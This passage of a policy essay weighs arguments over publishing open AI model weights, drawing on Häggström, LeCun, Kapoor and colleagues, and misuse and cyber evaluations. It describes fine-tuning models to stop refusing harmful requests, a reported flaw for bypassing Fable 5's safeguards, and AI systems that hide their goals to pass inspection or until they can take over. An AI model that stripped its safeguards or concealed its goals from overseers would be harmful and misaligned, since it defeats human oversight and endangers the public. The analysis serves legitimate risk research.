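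Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a more optimistic argument about AI takeover. The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If companies learn to make their closed models safe, those models will have six months to warn people and prepare defences before an equally capable open model appears, and the blogger expects the balance between attack and defence to favour humanity after that. How much this head start helps depends on how fast people can act on a warning. Six months may be enough to fix a web browser that updates itself, but not to replace the old software in every hospital and power station.

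A more basic objection, again reconstructed from Häggström's premises, is that the argument assumes someone can build a good AI. LeCun thinks engineers can do this by designing systems that pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, and he compares the task to making aircraft safe. Häggström holds that nobody has a convincing plan for alignment. Aircraft engineers learned a great deal from crashes, and an aircraft cannot fake good behavior to pass inspection. If AI models can hide their goals, having more of them does not necessarily provide more protection, especially if they are copies with the same hidden fault.

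But this objection applies to closed models too. *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that the big companies have not solved alignment either, so hobbyists with open models would not be ruining an existing solution. Häggström would agree about the companies, which is why he wants to halt them as well.

Good AI systems might defeat every AI attack and still leave people without control. In his Lund lecture Häggström described "centaur chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. People lost interest in the late 2010s, when it became almost impossible to beat an opponent who just did what the computer recommended. He fears that competition will similarly push people out of one decision after another until they have no influence over society. Defence against fast AI attacks would be an obvious place for this to begin, since waiting for a human to approve each response would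 slow it down.

### Who would control closed AI?

LeCun regards control by a few companies as the worst outcome. While at Meta, he told the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell that their warnings could lead to regulation of open research and leave a few companies in charge of the industry, according to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*. In his UN keynote, he said that people increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of consulting a source, and that before long the assistant will see and hear whatever they do. He argued that no assistant is unbiased, so if all of them come from a handful of American and Chinese companies, those companies' biases will shape the culture and politics of every other country. He said people need many different assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

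Häggström agrees with LeCun that concentrated power is a problem, but he could reply that his moratorium also applies to the companies LeCun distrusts. LeCun's objection is very strong against a government that bans only open weights, since that would leave the whole field to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is weaker against one that stops them all. Even then, inspectors would need the authority to enter data centres around the world, and whoever directed them would have considerable power. Häggström wants international agreements and democratic consent, but neither guarantees that officials would use that power well.

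Häggström could also answer that if a machine takes control from everyone, it matters little how widely people had shared the technology beforehand. This argument would not persuade LeCun, who thinks such a takeover is very unlikely. It should trouble Zuckerberg more, because he believes superintelligence is close.

LeCun compares limits on access to AI with fifteenth-century limits on the printing press and calls them "medieval obscurantism". The comparison fits his description of language models as stores of human knowledge. It fits Häggström's less well, because a model connected to the internet, unlike a book, can carry out an attack that its user could not have managed. A press was also useful to any town that could afford one. LeCun himself says that large language models need enormous amounts of memory and computing power to run, so publishing their weights shares control mainly among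 people who can pay for the hardware.

Zuckerberg wrote in a 2026 essay that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). He imagines an all-knowing agent for every person. But if Meta runs the agents on its own servers, it will still control them even though billions of people have access. Axios notes that Meta's policies let it train its systems on nearly every interaction people have with its AI service. This objection applies to every model except those whose weights Meta publishes, and Meta decides which ones those are. Its hesitation in 2025 showed how much the supply of open models can depend on one company's plans.

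### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government gave LeCun an example of dependence when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign citizens, even those living in America, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no way to verify each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off access worldwide, as Dubach explains in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the coming end of European digital sovereignty*.

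The government was concerned about a flaw that let users get around the safeguards. Anthropic called it narrow, said other models had the same weakness, and warned that such a standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

LeCun condemned the order at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." At the UN that month he offered an alternative called Project Tapestry, which he and colleagues at the non-profit AI Alliance had started after he left Meta. Each country or institution would train a shared model on its own computers, using its own material, and send the others only the numbers that record what the model had learned. Anyone could then adapt the finished model to local needs. Groups from the EU, Britain, India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and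 elsewhere attended the first workshop in Paris in May.

The suspension does not prove that every country needs its own model. Grimm, in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, argues that the Trump administration seems to have wanted to cut off everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were the easiest tool. On this view, America has no more control over AI than over other software, which has served European users fairly well. If so, the administration was not singling out Europeans, but a European hospital that relied on Fable 5 would still have lost access to it.

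Häggström responded on 15 June with a newsletter post, "On the future of Europe in the age of AI". In its subtitle he called the suspension a wake-up call for people, himself included, who had paid too little attention to the geopolitics of AI. He thereby admitted that national control matters, but he took no position on open weights in the subtitle.

In April 2023 Häggström had answered a related argument from Mathias Sundin, a former member of the Swedish parliament, who wrote in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a pause in AI training would let China overtake the West. Häggström replied that this kind of rhetoric could feed a dangerous race, and that Sundin was wrong to assume Chinese companies would be less willing to cooperate in avoiding a catastrophe. At Lund two years later, he said that rivalry between countries, mainly the United States and China, made it harder to apply an emergency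 brake.

These remarks suggest how Häggström might answer LeCun. Tapestry is meant to surpass the closed models, and LeCun says participants can join without authorisation. If it succeeds, it will add another competitor to the race and spread the training over many countries, so that no single government can stop it. This appeals to LeCun, but Häggström has reason to see it as a danger. He could also draw the opposite lesson from the events of June, because one order was enough to take a frontier model out of use everywhere within about a day. Anthropic complained that the standard would halt new deployments, but someone who wants a halt would hardly see that as an objection.

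Europe could also gain some independence without anyone publishing model weights. A government could buy the right to keep a copy of a closed model's weights on its own servers and have its own staff monitor how people use it. Washington could still cut off future versions, but it could not switch off that copy. American officials would have to permit the sale, and each additional government holding a copy would increase the risk of the weights leaking.

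## How do other defenders of open models reply, and what does the evidence show?

Support for open models extends well beyond Meta and LeCun. According to Astral Codex Ten, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, signed an open letter in favour of open-weight AI in 2026. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Many defenders argue about how much a particular release changes, and do not share LeCun's low opinion of language models.

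### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines and closed models. They agree with opponents of release that users can train away a model's safeguards and that the developer cannot take the weights back. But they argue that a model's ability to help someone do grave harm does not show that publishing it would add grave harm. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find online, a criminal gains little from it.

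To demonstrate marginal risk, a researcher has to describe the threat and the likely attackers, and establish how much of this harm already happens and what defences exist. The researcher then has to show what open models add, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the estimate depends on. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They also applied the method themselves in early 2024 and judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because hackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already made these much easier to produce.

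The method conflicts with Häggström's view of the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself show that open models add to the danger. Häggström would treat such a gap in the evidence as a reason to wait, while a developer who wants evidence of harm before holding back will treat it as permission to publish. Kapoor and colleagues do not settle which response is right, and they warn that their method is not a complete basis for release decisions because it does not weigh risks against benefits.

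They also set aside AI takeover, which they call speculative, and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Their reply therefore addresses misuse but not Häggström's main fear.

### What the misuse studies found

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, ran an event at MIT in which 17 people pretended to be terrorists trying to obtain a dangerous virus. The participants questioned the original version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version that other developers had retrained, for about $200, to stop refusing. The original almost always refused openly malicious questions, while the retrained version almost always tried to help. No participant gathered all the information they would have needed in one to three hours, though one came very close.

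The experiment shows that removing the safeguards made a large difference. But every participant had both models and could also search the web, so the results don't show how they would have done with the web alone. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that accurate information about such viruses was already online. They also cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over internet access in finding what a biological attack requires.

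However, Gopal and colleagues used Llama 2 to stand in for much more capable future models. Although the 2024 comparisons are good evidence that the models of that time added little, they don't show much about the models of 2026.

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had OpenAI's training methods and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests. Then they trained one version further on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

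The altered model scored below o3, OpenAI's closed model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by one point on that test. It also scored below o3 at hacking, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

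Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that on most biology tests at least one of them already scored about as well. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to attackers. The true addition may have been smaller, because they had not given the other models the same harmful training and so probably underestimated what attackers could already do. However, most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack, and OpenAI was evaluating its own model.

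This is close to the kind of evidence Häggström wants developers to produce before a release. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases can add up to a dangerous model. Suppose reviewers approve any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than one percentage point over the best model available. Twenty approved releases could then raise it by 20 points. Reviewers could prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2024.

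By 2026 open models had become far better at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June. The testers used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, including one they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the networks as one released almost seven months earlier. Its safeguards did little to hinder the testers.

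Attacks are also getting cheaper. One long run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with the older closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open model. At that price, an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also tested GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests but helped with all ten tasks that involved writing programs to exploit software flaws. On the full version of that benchmark, it scored 21% of the available marks, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

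The two institutes then tested a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome on the benchmark is being able to run any code on a victim's machine. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3 nevertheless worried OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company had signed the letter supporting open models. He warned in August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

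These tests measure what a model can do, not how much more damage people do because they have it. Researchers can get closer to measuring that extra damage with an uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such trials as a direct test of marginal risk, but calls misuse evaluation as a whole methodologically immature.

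Even so, the 2026 results make Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for hacking look out of date. They assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The first assumption now depends partly on the strongest models staying closed. Security firms with access to Mythos had better tools than a criminal with GLM-5.2, and would have lost that advantage if Anthropic had published the weights.

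### Would someone else release it anyway?

Defenders of open models often say that a company achieves nothing by withholding a model if a competitor will soon publish one just as good. How much withholding achieves depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding the first day on which the public could use a closed model with the same score as a given open model. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index of general ability and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Epoch researcher Barry finds a larger gap for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

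| Source | Ability | Gap between the best open and closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The smaller figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can train for a test they have seen. The closed companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

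Chinese companies lead in open models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lead matters more to the "someone else will" argument than China's share of all open releases, because an attacker needs only one good model. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

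These figures support the argument for only some companies. Amazon would have kept very little from attackers by withholding Ergo on 1 December, because the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks. But if Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer on Raschka's list, everyone would get abilities that no open model yet has. The argument therefore applies to companies that follow but not to the leader, and Häggström mainly objects to releasing models at the front. It also becomes circular if every company relies on it, since each would publish because it expects the others to.

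In 2023, Mathias Sundin made a version of the same argument, applied to countries and to training instead of weights, when he warned that a pause would let China overtake the West. Häggström said the warning could feed the race. In his Swedish blog post about the exchange, he complained that Sundin dismissed the risks as "pure speculation" without engaging with the research. Sundin said on Twitter that he put the risk of AI destroying humanity at 0% because humanity would avoid it. Häggström answered that he hoped so too, but that people would have to take the danger seriously to avoid it.

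Later events give Häggström some support on China. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In November Z.ai published safety guidelines for open models with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists managing open-weight risks as an area of mutual interest because the models spread across borders.

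Still, a two-week delay is much less than a pause, and Z.ai did publish the model. Sundin's prediction remains untested because nobody paused. Sundin and Häggström also draw different policies from the rivalry between the US and China. Sundin argues that if China will not stop, an American company loses by stopping alone. Häggström wants a binding agreement between governments for the same reason.

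### What outside researchers gain

Independent safety researchers have strong reasons to want open weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of research on AI safety, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) are impossible without them. Others can repeat an experiment only if the model remains available, and companies regularly retire closed models. Some research also requires a model without safety filters. One group wanted to simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech, and could not have used a model that refused to produce such speech.

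CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without help from Z.ai by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running the model on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of Mythos Preview and two other American models, it used versions with the outer safeguards switched off. A doctoral student, unlike a government institute, probably cannot arrange that kind of access.

This is awkward for Häggström, who would allow work on superintelligence to resume only once developers could guarantee safety. Such a guarantee would require research, and a ban on all open models would shut out many of the people best placed to check the companies' claims.

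Häggström's argument doesn't require a ban that broad. Much of this research can use models that are several months old, so a delay before publishing frontier weights would hinder it less than a permanent ban. Researchers would lose most where a dangerous behaviour appears only in the newest systems. For some questions, such as how a bias got into a model, researchers need the training data as well as the weights.

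### Can society wait for a warning?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes a political argument for waiting. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one begins. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the hacking of Hugging Face. He concludes that campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where the first serious harm would come too late to serve as a warning.

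He thinks hacking doesn't meet that condition. Criminals may do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but he expects governments to ban the models long before the internet collapses. He makes a similar argument about bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small attack would therefore lead to a ban before anyone could carry out a huge one.

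Alexander acknowledges a weakness in this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between the arrival of a mildly dangerous model and that of a catastrophic one. Suppose, for illustration, that this interval is a year and that attacks happen at random, once every two years on average. The chance of no attack during the interval, and so of no warning, is *e*^(−0.5), or about 61%. If AI raises the rate to two attacks a year, the chance falls to about 14%. But if faster progress also shortens the interval to three months, the chance returns to about 61%. Alexander thinks the number of attacks will probably rise along with their deadliness, and that hacking will alarm people in any case.

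With open weights, the warning has to come earlier than his argument suggests. Nobody can recall published weights, so it has to come before a developer releases the catastrophic model, not just before someone uses it. The Centre for Future Generations says that the world has not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but that they are tracked so little that people may notice a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

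Alexander does not extend his argument for waiting to AI takeover, the danger that concerns Häggström most. Like Häggström, he expects a superintelligent system to hide its intentions until it is ready to win, so he considers it foolish to wait for a first attack. Learning from limited harm is a reasonable policy for fraud and most hacking, but it is risky for engineered pandemics.

### Middle positions

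Z.ai and Concordia AI's guidelines combine several compromises. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Under the framework, developers may publish the weights of green models, should release yellow models in stages or to approved users, and should suspend the release of red models.

Their example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its servers, and finally published the weights. This partly meets Häggström's concern about discovering a danger too late, because the company could have withdrawn the model during the early stages. But two weeks is short compared with the months it can take users to discover what a model can do, so most of that concern remains. Delaying the release of the weights until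 defenders had repaired the flaws the model could find would do more to protect against hacking.

Tse and colleagues also want the threshold for danger to be lower for open models than for closed ones. They want testers to judge an open model by the most harmful version a skilled team could make from it. Testers should also consider how well society could cope, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once defences have improved. Thresholds like these would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström wants, and would supply the cut-off missing from his essays. However, they depend on the kind of testing he distrusts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that nobody yet knows how to estimate rigorously the worst a model might do after realistic tampering. A company's own threshold would also not provide the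 public consent he asks for.

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. This targets the weakest point of open models, since users can't reactivate knowledge the model never had. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining much better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, with no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information in a document or through a search tool, and researchers don't yet know which texts produce which abilities.

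OpenAI's results are less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that the company filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. This suggests that mild filtering achieves little, but it doesn't refute the studies of stricter filtering, since a model can still learn a lot from half a dataset.

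Filtering training data could address Häggström's concern about biological misuse. It would do much less about hacking and very little about loss of control, because a model trained without text about viruses can still pursue the wrong goals.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. On Häggström's premises, this misplaces the burden of proof, because developers should have to show that releasing thousands of copies nobody can shut down is safe. However, Tse and colleagues' guidelines do include loss of control among the red lines. A developer that followed the guidelines would suspend the release of a model that crossed that line, provided its tests detected the problem before it published the weights.
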